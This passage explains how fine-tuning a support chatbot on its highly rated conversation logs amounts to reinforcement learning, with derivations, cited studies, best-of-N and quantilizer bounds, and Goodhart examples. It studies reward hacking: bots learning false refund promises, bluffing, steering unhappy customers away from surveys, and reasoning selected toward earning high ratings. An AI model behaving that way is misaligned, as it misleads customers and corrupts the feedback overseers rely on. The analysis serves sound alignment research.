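If the company kept a random 32% of its conversations, filtering would not change the bot's behavior. Every reply to a problem would have the same pass probability, so s(x, y) would equal p(x) and π1 would equal π0. The same holds for any filter unrelated to the reply, such as one that keeps conversations from customers who give everybody a 5.

A filter that is only weakly related to the reply has very little effect. In Russo's example, an agent chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After one round of imitating the successes, it chooses them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves the related result that a model retrained on the outputs users pick, such as their favorite of several generated images,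 stops changing only when all of its outputs are equally appealing.

Ratings depend partly on luck, so some poor replies pass the filter and stay in the training data. In a numerical version of a case constructed by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a bot gives a good reply 10% of the time and a poor reply 90% of the time. Good replies pass the filter 90% of the time and poor replies 10%. Out of 100 conversations, the filter keeps nine with good replies and nine with poor ones. A model that imitates these conversations perfectly therefore gives the poor reply half the time, even with unlimited data. That is down from 90%, but anyone who compared the two pass rates would choose the good reply every time.

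Luck does more harm when some failures are worse than others. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a gambling game in which the logged player chose among three actions equally often. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble but never pays exactly 1. A model that imitates only the rounds that paid 1 takes the first action two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time, for an average of −0.17. More data does not help, because the filter removes every round in which the second action lost. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real tasks with this kind of randomness.

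A support bot can also take risks, for example by telling customers whose payment failed to try again without checking whether the first payment went through. Some customers get their order and are happy, while others pay twice. The kept set contains mostly conversations with the happy customers. The pass probability reflects how often the advice goes wrong but not how badly, because a mildly annoyed customer and one charged twice for a holiday each count as one discarded conversation.

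The cut-off itself can favor risky replies. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one reply always gets a 4, while another gets a 5 one time in five and a 1 otherwise. A company that keeps only conversations rated 5 trains its model entirely on the second reply, even though that reply's average rating is 1.8.

In conversations with several turns, the customer's messages are also partly a matter of luck. Russo points out that a model can imitate the actions in successful attempts but cannot re-create the lucky events around them. In the kept conversations, more customers than usual gave the right order number the first time and understood the instructions. The new bot will serve the usual mix of customers, but its training data will contain fewer examples of how to help a confused one.

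All of this assumes that the company has enough conversations for luck to average out for each reply, which may not be true for a rare problem. If three customers report the same unusual fault and only one conversation passes the filter, the bot has only that example to imitate, even if the customer rated it highly for some other reason.

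## Why imitating the kept conversations maximizes reward

In the refund example, one round of filtering raises the pass rate from 32% to 44.4%. The new bot gives the three replies 43.75%, 31.25% and 25% of the time, and multiplying these shares by each reply's pass rate gives the new total (0.4375 × 0.2 + 0.3125 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8). A reinforcement learning algorithm with the rating as its reward is designed to produce the same kind of increase, but here the fine-tuning job never received a rating.

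Two derivations explain why imitating the kept conversations increases reward. In the first, fine-tuning on these conversations starts by moving the model in exactly the direction reinforcement learning would. In the second, a model that fits them better than the old bot did must also have a higher pass rate.

### The same gradient

Let the reward be 1 if a conversation passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward J(π) is the pass rate of policy π, and J(π0) = p. The gradient ∇J lists how fast the pass rate changes with each model parameter. Moving the parameters along the gradient raises the pass rate fastest.

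For a single problem x, the pass rate is a sum over possible replies:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) × s(x, y)

The pass probability s(x, y) depends on the customers and the filter, so only π changes with the parameters. By the rules of calculus, ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, which means that ∇π can be replaced with π × ∇ log π:

∇J(π) = Σ π(y | x) × s(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) = E[ r × ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π(· | x)

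This is the policy gradient, the basis of REINFORCE, a simple algorithm Williams published in 1992. After the model replies, REINFORCE adjusts the parameters to make that reply more likely, in proportion to the reward it received. When rewards are 0 or 1, only replies that pass contribute to the update, and each contributes ∇ log π(y | x).

Fine-tuning on the kept set also follows ∇ log π(y | x), averaged over the kept conversations. These make up a fraction p of the logs, so their average is the total over all the logs, with failures counted as zero, divided by p:

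average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the kept set = E[ r × ∇ log π(y | x) ] / p, with y drawn from π0(· | x)

If training starts from the bot that produced the logs, then π = π0 and the right-hand side is ∇J / p. The first fine-tuning step is therefore a REINFORCE step scaled by 1/p, which changes its length but not its direction.

The refund example confirms the arithmetic. Suppose the model has only three parameters, one score for each reply, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do. The fine-tuning gradient for each score is the reply's share of the kept set minus its old share. The policy gradient is the old share times the reply's pass probability minus p, or old share × (pass probability − p).

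| Reply | Fine-tuning gradient | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Honest refusal | −0.2625 | −0.084 |
| Permitted alternative | +0.1125 | +0.036 |
| False promise | +0.15 | +0.048 |

Every number in the middle column is the number to its right divided by 0.32. Honest refusals become less likely even though the training data contains no failed conversations, because the probabilities sum to one and the other two replies become more likely.

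The identity also holds across a mixture of problems. Password resets make up a larger share of the kept set than of the traffic, by a factor of p(x) / p. But the fine-tuning gradient for each problem is its policy gradient divided by p(x), so p(x) cancels and the total gradient is ∇J / p.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on expert answers with the policy gradient. The policy gradient differs in that it includes a reward and uses replies from the model itself. Fine-tuning a chatbot on filtered logs of its own conversations removes both differences, because the filter acts as the reward and the bot wrote the replies.

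Most practical versions of REINFORCE also subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that training makes replies that score below it less likely. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient with a baseline of zero, which gives every example the same weight however often the model already succeeds at that problem. On fresh logs from the bot itself, adding a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, as Le Roux and colleagues note. It only makes the estimate from a limited number of conversations less noisy.

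### A lower bound on the pass rate

The gradient identity holds only at the start of training, because after the first step the model differs from the bot that wrote the logs and the two gradients begin to diverge. A different argument covers the rest of training.

Let q be any probability distribution over the replies to x. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the pass rate unchanged:

log J(π) = log Σ q(y) × [ π(y | x) × s(x, y) / q(y) ]

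The sum is now an average under q. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log J(π) ≥ Σ q(y) × log[ π(y | x) × s(x, y) / q(y) ]

The right-hand side, called F(π, q), is a lower bound on the log of the pass rate. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) uses a bound of this kind to present reinforcement learning as a search for good data, q, and a good policy, π. An algorithm can improve either one while holding the other fixed.

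With the policy fixed at π0, selection gives the distribution of replies q that maximizes F. This q is proportional to π0(y | x) × s(x, y), which is the distribution of replies in the kept set. The fraction inside the logarithm then equals p for every reply, so the inequality becomes an equality and F(π0, q) = log p.

Imitation is the step that improves the policy. With q fixed at the kept set, the only part of F that depends on π is Σ q(y) × log π(y | x), the fine-tuning objective. Together, the two steps give

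log J(π) ≥ log p + G

where G is how much higher the average log-probability of the kept replies is under the new model than under the old bot. Any gain in the fine-tuning objective therefore raises the guaranteed pass rate, to p × e^G. In the refund example, a perfect imitator has a G of about 0.163, which guarantees a pass rate of at least 37.7%. The actual rate, 44.4%, is higher because the bound is conservative.

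The guarantee holds only if the gain carries over to new conversations of the same kind, since a model that had memorized its training examples would show a large G on them but might serve new customers no better. Customers must also rate the new bot's replies as they rated the same replies from the old one. The guarantee covers only ratings, so if false promises pass the filter most often, the same argument implies that the new bot will make more of them.

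### Methods that use the same two steps

Statisticians call this alternation expectation maximization. They use it to fit models with unobserved quantities, by first estimating those quantities and then fitting the model as if the estimates were data. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) mapped the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule Hinton had proposed in 1989, onto expectation maximization. This let them identify circumstances in which the rule is guaranteed to raise the average reward even when it changes the parameters by a large amount. The guarantee is useful for a company that fine-tunes to convergence on a month of logs, because doing so changes the parameters much more than one gradient step does.

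Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control*, generalized this framework for robots. Many learning algorithms of the time were too slow or required random movements that could not be tried on a physical robot. Peters and Schaal reduced the problem to regression, in which the robot learns to reproduce its recorded actions, each weighted in proportion to its reward. A support desk has a similar reason to prefer learning from logs, because random replies would go to real customers.

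Reward-weighted regression uses every example. If a company used star ratings as weights, a conversation rated 5 would count five times as much as one rated 1, but the bot would still learn a little from the lower-rated one. Filtered behavior cloning is the special case in which each weight is 0 or 1. Eysenbach and colleagues group both methods with algorithms that keep the best 10% of recent experience.

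Advantage-weighted regression gives each example a weight of e^(advantage / β), where the advantage is the example's reward minus the average reward for that situation, and β is a constant that the designer chooses. With β at 0.5, a successful password reset, where 90% pass, has an advantage of 0.1 and a weight of 1.2. A successful refund dispute, where 32% pass, has an advantage of 0.68 and a weight of 3.9. Successes therefore get more weight on problems where success is unusual, whereas a plain filter gives the two conversations equal weight. Failures stay in the training data with a small weight.

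OpenAI used a filter of this type to train text-davinci-002, one of its main models in 2022. Its documentation described a method called FeedME, which fine-tuned a model on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The selection step is the same as in a support desk that keeps only five-star conversations, although the labelers rated the quality of outputs and support customers rate an experience. For the successor, text-davinci-003, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which outputs people prefer.

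### Qin and Springenberg's correction

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, apply the older theory to the fine-tuning of large language models. They start from a different inequality, u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the ratio of the new model's probability for a reply to the old one's. The result is a bound on the pass rate itself:

J(π) ≥ p × (1 + G)

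In the refund example, this bound guarantees 37.2%, slightly less than the bound from Jensen's inequality. Both bounds loosen as the model moves away from the policy that produced the logs.

Qin and Springenberg show the drawback of this with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever gives 1 every time. The logged player pulled each equally often, for an average reward of 3/4. Filtering out the pulls that gave nothing leaves twice as many pulls of the right lever as of the left. A model that imitates the remaining pulls chooses the right lever two-thirds of the time and averages 5/6, which is better than the logged player but worse than always pulling the right lever.

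The bound explains why training stops there. One-third of the kept examples are lucky pulls of the left lever. The best possible policy never pulls that lever, so it gives these examples a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, this policy scores lower on the fine-tuning objective than every mixture of the two levers.

The correction, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, weights each kept example by the probability that a recent copy of the model gives it, divided by its probability under the original policy. In the lever example, a model that pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time gives right pulls a weight of 4/3 and left pulls a weight of 2/3. If it fits the reweighted examples exactly, it pulls the right lever four-fifths of the time, and after another such update, eight-ninths. With further updates, it approaches always pulling the right lever.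 The discarded failures affect this result indirectly, because removing them made the left lever rarer in the kept set.

Qin and Springenberg tested the weighted method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 1,000 selected examples of worked reasoning. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the weighted method scored 66.7% and ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%, and on the MATH 500 test they were nearly equal. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the weighted method trained about as steadily as the paper's own method but ended with lower scores.

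They also tried a version for data with several grades of quality. It copies each example once for every threshold the example's score exceeds. A company could do the same with star ratings. On a simulated kitchen task, where a robot learned from only the top 5% of recordings, ordinary fine-tuning scored 45.6. Copying by quality raised this to 58.2, and importance weights raised it to 61.8, although the results varied by several points between training runs.

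With a tighter bound, training optimizes the rating more closely, which is not always better for a support desk. In the refund example, training on one filtered log without importance weighting stops at 25% false promises, while adding the weighting would keep moving the bot toward promising every customer a refund.

### Where filtering and reinforcement learning part ways

The gradient identity assumes that the bot learns from its own logs. If the logs come from human staff or a stronger model, the average is over their replies instead. Fine-tuning on the kept conversations then follows a policy gradient in which the reward is multiplied by μ(y | x) / π(y | x), where μ(y | x) is the probability that the logging agent gives reply y. Suppose staff answer a certain complaint by offering to call the customer back 40% of the time, while the bot does so 1% of the time. Each successful callback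 then counts as if its reward were 40 instead of 1. The customer was satisfied because a person called, but the bot learns to make the offer whether or not it can arrange a call.

The lower bound equals the true pass rate only when the model matches the agent that wrote the logs. When they differ, raising the bound may not raise the pass rate. If a bot already satisfies more customers than the staff do, learning from the staff's best conversations can make it worse.

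Expert demonstrations are an extreme case, since there may be only one written answer to each question. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) explain that the implied reward for such an answer is 1 / π(y | x), so it is largest for answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Dynamic Fine-Tuning corrects for this by multiplying each example's contribution by the model's probability for it. On mathematics problems, with 10,000 training examples, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 27.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 16.7%. But correcting the reward can do harm if nothing limits how far the model moves. On medical questions, Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered the score of Llama 2 7B from 31.4% to 29.2%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the model concentrates on a shrinking set of examples that it already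 favors. When they added a penalty for moving away from the original model, the medical score rose to 42.0%.

The filter also removes failed conversations. This doesn't change the average gradient on the first step, but as training continues on the same logs, the model keeps moving toward a fixed mixture of replies that includes every poor one that got a high rating by chance. Le Roux and colleagues point out that training without negative examples tends to keep the model near the policy that produced the data, which limits its progress until someone collects new data.

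Adding the failures back with a reward of −1 is risky because the objective can then grow without limit if the model drives the probability of a failed reply toward zero. Le Roux and colleagues show that this eventually wrecks the model. Online reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the model rarely generates a reply again once it has become unlikely, whereas a fixed log keeps that reply at its original frequency. In their experiments with Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell substantially as the model moved away from the data. Their own algorithm trains on successes as in ordinary fine-tuning, but reduces the weight of a failure as the model becomes less likely to repeat it. Discarding failures is crude but stable, which partly explains its popularity.

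The last difference is exploration. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies throughout training, so a kind of reply that was rare at first can become common enough to vary and improve. With a fixed log, if the old bot never asked customers for a photograph of a damaged item, the new one can't learn that such conversations would have gone well. The same limit protects the company from some forms of reward hacking, since the filter can't select a trick that isn't in the log. The limit lasts only until the new bot goes into service and starts producing its own logs.

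### A comparison on customer-service dialogues

*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares filtering with other ways of learning from logged rewards. Their work at ASAPP, a call center software company, used three collections of customer-agent conversations: ABCD for retail customer service, MultiWOZ for tasks such as booking hotels and trains, and TaskMaster-3 for movie tickets.

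The researchers first trained a small language model, distilGPT2, to imitate the human agents. This model then wrote its own replies, and a program gave each reply a score of 1 if its meaning was close enough to what the human had written and 0 otherwise. The researchers used these replies for further training in several ways. One model learned from all of them. Another learned only from the top-scoring ones, which is filtered behavior cloning on the model's own output.

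A third model used return conditioning. It trained on every reply, each preceded by a label giving its score, and the researchers then prompted it with the label for a high score. With unlimited data and 0-or-1 rewards, this should produce the same policy as filtering, since both methods reproduce what the old model wrote when it succeeded. The table shows the share of replies that met the similarity threshold when the models trained on 80% of the generated data.

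| Training | ABCD | MultiWOZ | TaskMaster-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.6% | 13.0% | 44.6% |
| All of its own replies | 28.5% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Top-scoring replies only | 30.7% | 17.9% | 45.3% |
| Return conditioning | 32.1% | 17.1% | 46.0% |

Training on the filtered conversations raised the reward on all three collections, as the theory predicts, but some of the gain came from the extra training rather than the filtering. On MultiWOZ, training on all replies, without filtering, added 3.3 of the 4.9 points. On ABCD, filtering accounts for 2.2 of the 3.1 points.

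With 20% of the data, return conditioning beat filtering on all three collections, although on TaskMaster-3 both scored below the base model, at 43.6% and 43.1%. The gap between the two methods narrowed as the data grew. This fits the view that both methods approach the same policy, but filtering needs more data to reach it because it discards the low-scoring replies. As the researchers raised the filter's cut-off, similarity to the human replies rose and then fell.

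Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow from each possible next token, so it can learn from failures as well as successes. Sodhi and colleagues found it better at ranking replies than at writing them, so they compared the methods on choosing the best of several replies from the base model. On ABCD, the Q-learning model's choices met the threshold 28.5% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the filtered model, 25.7% for return conditioning and 25.1% for the base model. On TaskMaster-3, the rates were 43.9% for Q-learning, 44.2% for return conditioning and 42.6% for the filtered model.

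The researchers also tried online reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. On ABCD it reached 27.4%, no better than the base model, and each pass through the data took about four times as long as with filtering. The models were tiny by current standards, and PPO is sensitive to its settings, so this result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning today. But it does show that filtering can sometimes improve a metric more than an algorithm designed to optimize it.

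People who compared 100 sets of replies also preferred the newer models. On a scale of 1 to 3, they rated similarity to the human agent's reply at 1.98 for the base model, 2.27 for the filtered model and 2.36 for the return-conditioned model. For relevance, the ratings were 2.62, 2.78 and 2.85. But in one example, the base model and the filtered model both generated a request for an account ID after the customer had said they didn't have one. The reward measured how similar a reply was to a human agent's, and didn't include customer satisfaction or the outcome of the conversation.

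*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022), which introduced this form of Q-learning, reports a larger effect from filtering. In a dialogue about images, fine-tuning on the filtered data scored −7.48 on average, compared with −10.85 for fine-tuning on all the data. Scores closer to zero are better.

### Selected for, but not necessarily sought

A training process that maximizes the rating doesn't necessarily produce a bot that tries to get high ratings. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Such a support bot would rather get a 5 from a customer whose parcel is still missing than find the parcel for a customer who never leaves a rating. Turner argues that policy-gradient training,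 including REINFORCE, does not generally create such agents.

Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* makes the same point by correcting a common comparison with dog training. A dog that sits for a biscuit gets to enjoy it, but a model receives nothing, because the reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's parameters. Ringer suggests a grimmer comparison, in which someone asks 100 dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. Eventually all the dogs sit on command without ever having had a biscuit.

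Fine-tuning on a kept set fits this picture particularly well because the training file contains no ratings. The bot in the refund example can make more false promises without any concept of a survey, because fine-tuning has simply made it more likely to begin its reply with "Certainly".

Ringer also describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues using the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When the researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. In training, "go right" had earned the same reward as "go to the coin", so the reward gave no basis for selecting one rule over the other. A support bot could likewise learn to promise refunds to angry customers from data in which doing so happened to earn high ratings.

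A bot with a habit of promising refunds would do so even on a channel with no survey, so a company could find the habit by reading transcripts from any channel. A bot that tried to get high ratings might instead be honest where nobody rates it. It might also find new ways to raise its score, such as steering unhappy customers away from the survey.

Selection can nevertheless favor a model with such a goal, as Ringer concedes. A model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with the reward will score well, so training will tend to reinforce it. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a reason why that goal might be the reward itself or something close to it. A single goal that works in every situation is simple, and training reinforces widely useful patterns more often than narrow ones. "Do what gets a high rating" applies to refunds, resets and late parcels,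 while each separate habit helps with only one kind of problem.

Critics dispute how strong this pressure is. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Models Don't Get Reward* objects that training changes a model in small steps, so it may be unable to reach a high-scoring model if the models in between score poorly. Others think Turner's conclusion is too broad. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, records the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has limited the essay's claim to policy-gradient methods that don't build a model of their environment.

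Whether a bot trained on filtered logs acquires the goal of earning high ratings depends partly on what the old bot wrote. As in the garden-hose conversation, an agent's working notes can become training targets along with its messages. Suppose the notes in a few conversations considered what would please the customer enough to earn a 5, and these conversations passed the filter more often than average. The filter would then make that reasoning more common, as it does any text that precedes a high rating. A bot whose logs contain no such reasoning could still acquire the goal in a form that its notes don't reveal, but the filter would have much less to select.

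## How strictness sets the pressure of one round

A company that filters its logs also has to decide how strict the filter should be. It can train on the best four conversations in five or on only the best one in a hundred. The pass rate, p, limits how far one round of training can move the bot. Noise in the ratings usually keeps the actual change well below that limit.

### A ceiling of log(1/p)

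For a single kind of problem, filtering multiplies the probability of each reply by s(x, y) / p. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the new bot's replies:

KL(π1 ‖ π0) = E[ log( s(x, y) / p ) ] = log(1/p) + E[ log s(x, y) ], with y drawn from π1(· | x)

A pass probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero and the divergence is at most log(1/p). The divergence equals log(1/p) only if the reply alone determines whether it passes.

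| Pass rate | Most the policy can move | Most any reply's probability can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 nats | 1.25 times |
| 10% | 2.30 nats | 10 times |
| 1% | 4.61 nats | 100 times |

In the refund example, the ceiling is 1.14 nats, but the bot moves only 0.16 nats. That 0.16 is also the value of G in the lower bound on the pass rate, because the two quantities are equal for a perfect imitator. The filter is noisy, since one honest refusal in five passes and one false promise in five fails. The other 0.98 nats measure how unusual the kept customers were, given the replies they received. These customers were more generous than most, and fine-tuning the bot does not make the next customers more generous.

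A low pass rate can therefore overstate the pressure. On the fundraising platform that Potteiger studied, a filter for scores of 4 or 5 would keep about 5% of all conversations, which gives a ceiling of 3 nats. But most of the discarded conversations have no rating. If the reply had no effect on whether customers answered the survey, the response rate would cancel out of s / p. The ceiling would then depend only on the share of rated conversations that scored 4 or 5, which was 91%, and would be 0.10 nats. It would be higher if the bot could influence who answers.

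### Best-of-N

Most research on the strictness of selection concerns best-of-N, in which a model drafts N replies to the same prompt and a scorer picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N means a lower pass rate. Developers often use the method without retraining the model, but they can also fine-tune on the winning replies. Meta did this with Llama 2, according to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

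To find how far best-of-N moves the policy, give each reply a rank u from 0 to 1, equal to the share of possible replies that score below it. The winner of N drafts has rank u with density N × u^(N−1), so best-of-N multiplies a reply's probability by that amount. The average of log u over the winners is −1/N, which gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Best-of-N sampling moves the policy by 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 3.62 nats for N = 100. A noise-free filter that keeps the top 10% moves it by 2.30 nats, which is further than best-of-10 because the best of ten drafts falls outside the top 10% of possible replies about 35% of the time.

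The formula assumes continuous scores, so that no two replies tie. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a model gives two answers equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0. Best-of-N returns the bad answer only if all N drafts are bad. However large N becomes, the policy moves by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. A filter that keeps only the good answer has a pass rate of 50%, and its ceiling is also log 2. The formula is close to exact when each possible reply is very improbable, as with long texts, and the scorer gives each one a distinct score. Support ratings don't meet the second condition, because they have at most a few levels.

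Best-of-N also differs from filtering a support log because it picks one winner for every prompt, so easy prompts have no advantage. A support log holds one reply per customer, so the filter compares customers as well as replies. For the earlier even mix of password resets and refund disputes, the overall pass rate is 61% and the ceiling is 0.49 nats. Of that, 0.12 nats comes from the change in the mix of problems, which doesn't alter any replies. The ceiling for disputes alone is still 1.14 nats, so a filter that looks lenient over the whole log can be strict on the problems where an honest answer disappoints people.

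A company could have its bot draft several replies to each customer, but the customer would rate only the one the bot sent. The company would need another scorer, such as a reward model, to compare the drafts.

### Quantilizers and a limit on harm

In 2015, Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a way to pursue an imperfect objective without pushing it to the extreme (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction, for example the top 10%. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, implements this by ranking recorded demonstrations by score and imitating only the best. This is filtered behavior cloning, with the policy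 that produced the demonstrations as the trusted distribution.

Taylor proved that a quantilizer can increase harm only by a limited factor, and the proof also covers noisy filters. Let c(x, y) be any cost that is never negative. Its average under the new policy is

Σ π0(y | x) × s(x, y) × c(x, y) / p ≤ Σ π0(y | x) × c(x, y) / p

because s(x, y) is at most 1. The right-hand side is the average cost under the old policy divided by p. A filter with a pass rate of 10% can therefore raise the expected cost at most tenfold, and one with a pass rate of 1% at most a hundredfold. Nobody has to measure the cost or even think of it in advance.

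Suppose each false promise in the refund example costs the shop $50 in complaints and goodwill payments. As the share of disputes with a false promise rises from 10% to 25%, the average cost per dispute rises from $5 to $12.50, which is below the limit of $15.63 ($5 / 0.32).

No rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If every possible expected harm must stay within 1/p times its original level, no reply can become more than 1/p times as likely, since that reply might be the only harmful one. Within this limit, a quantilizer maximizes the expected score by making the top-scoring replies 1/p times as likely and dropping the rest. Best-of-N has a matching guarantee with N in place of 1/p, which follows from the bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

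The guarantee gives more protection when false promises are rarer in the trusted distribution. If human staff make a false promise in one of every 10,000 disputes, even a filter that keeps only 1% of their disputes cannot raise the rate above 1%. If the old bot makes a false promise in one of every ten disputes, a filter that keeps 10% could raise the rate to 100%. The baseline rate also changes once the retrained bot starts producing the logs.

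The limit applies to one conversation at a time, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a regulator investigates only when two particular customers both receive false promises. In the refund example, the chance of that rises from 1% to 6.25%, a 6.25-fold increase that exceeds the 3.125-fold limit for a single conversation.

Carey also points out that quantilizing has the best worst-case guarantee when the score can overstate performance by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. When the score understates performance, as ratings do for an honest refusal that saves a customer trouble later, either plain imitation or full optimization has a better worst case.

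### Quality, pleasing and luck

The guarantee covers the worst case. A simple statistical model gives a better idea of what usually happens. Suppose a conversation's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: the quality of the service (variance 1), pleasing behavior that does not help the customer (variance 0.5), and luck (variance 2.5). The total variance is 4, so the standard deviation of the score is 2.

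The top 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept scores average 3.51 points above the mean. When the parts of a score are independent and normal, each contributes to this excess in proportion to its variance. Quality has a quarter of the variance, so it contributes 0.88 points, while pleasing contributes 0.44 and luck contributes 2.19.

| Pass rate | Kept scores above average | From quality | From pleasing | From luck |
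|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 3.51 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 2.19 |
| 1% | 5.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 3.33 |

Luck in the kept scores does not carry over to deployment. With a pass rate of 10%, the new bot's average score therefore rises by only 1.32 points, of which only 0.88 come from better service. The total rise is just over a third of the gain one would expect from the kept set.

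This is a mild case of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four ways this can happen. This case is regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. If a coach picks basketball players by height alone, the team will be better than average, but not by as much as its height suggests.

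In this model, quality gains two points for every point of pleasing, however strict the filter is. If pleasing is harmless, stricter filtering therefore always improves the service. If a point of pleasing does more harm than two points of quality do good, even a lenient filter makes the service worse, and a stricter one makes it worse still. Lowering the pass rate from 10% to 1% raises both gains by about half but leaves only a tenth as much training data.

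### When a stricter filter worsens the mix

The constant proportions depend on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Suppose instead that 0.5% of the old bot's replies are far too generous, such as a full refund and a voucher for a minor complaint, and that these replies always get the highest scores. If the filter keeps 80% of replies, they make up 0.6% of the kept set. If it keeps 10%, they make up 5%, and if it keeps 1%, they make up half. A company that tested only lenient filters would see almost no sign of the problem.

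*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the general case of best-of-N. In its model, the score is the true quality, which has an upper limit, plus an independent error. The effect of increasing N on the winner's true quality depends on how quickly large errors become rare. With normally distributed errors, the winner's quality keeps rising toward the maximum. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat more extreme values, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, whose extremes are much more common, it eventually falls back to the average quality of an unselected reply.

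The most likely explanation of an extreme score depends on how the errors are distributed. When errors are normally distributed, a slightly larger error is much less likely, so a very high score probably reflects high quality as well as a large error. When they have heavy tails, a huge error is hardly less likely than a large one, so a very high score is almost no evidence of quality. A filter that keeps only the highest scores then selects a random sample if the error is luck, and the bot stays as it was. If the error comes from something the bot did, such as giving away vouchers, the bot learns to do it more.

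Heavy tails harm some other methods more. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a KL penalty can put a small probability on extremely high-scoring replies and gain a lot of reward for little divergence. Best-of-N is more limited because it makes no reply more than N times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N avoids the severe failures of KL-penalized training for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Similarly, a filter that keeps a fraction p of conversations makes none of them more than 1/p times as likely.

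Errors can also do damage without heavy tails if they vary more for poor replies than for good ones. Suppose half of the old bot's replies are careful and half are bluffs, confident guesses made without looking anything up. Careful replies score 1 point higher on average, but scores for bluffs vary more, because a lucky guess delights the customer and a wrong one infuriates them. Both kinds of score are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for careful replies and 1.5 for bluffs.

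| Pass rate | Careful replies in the kept set |
|---|---|
| No filter | 50% |
| 80% | 59% |
| 33% | 67% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 1% | 41% |

Moderate filtering makes the bot bluff less often. The reduction is largest when the filter keeps about a third of the log, and it disappears when the filter keeps only about 2.3%. A bot trained on the top 1% would bluff more often than the old one, even though bluffs score worse on average.

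Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive the equivalent for best-of-N. If wrong answers have the lower average score but the larger spread, they catch up with correct ones at roughly

N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

With the numbers above, this is e², or about seven drafts. Yano and colleagues then used several reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance, so the conditions for this reversal are common in practice.

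Quality and pleasing the customer can also conflict only at the extreme. In ordinary support replies they may go together, because a bot that looks up the order is also likely to explain things politely. But once a problem is fully solved, quality can't rise further, and the bot can raise its score only by pleasing the customer more. A customer who makes a mistaken claim may give a 5 only if the bot agrees with it. Demski and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, where optimization reaches a range in which the usual correlation no longer holds. It may give no warning at mild levels of optimization, so they say that tightening a quantilizer's cut-off can seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

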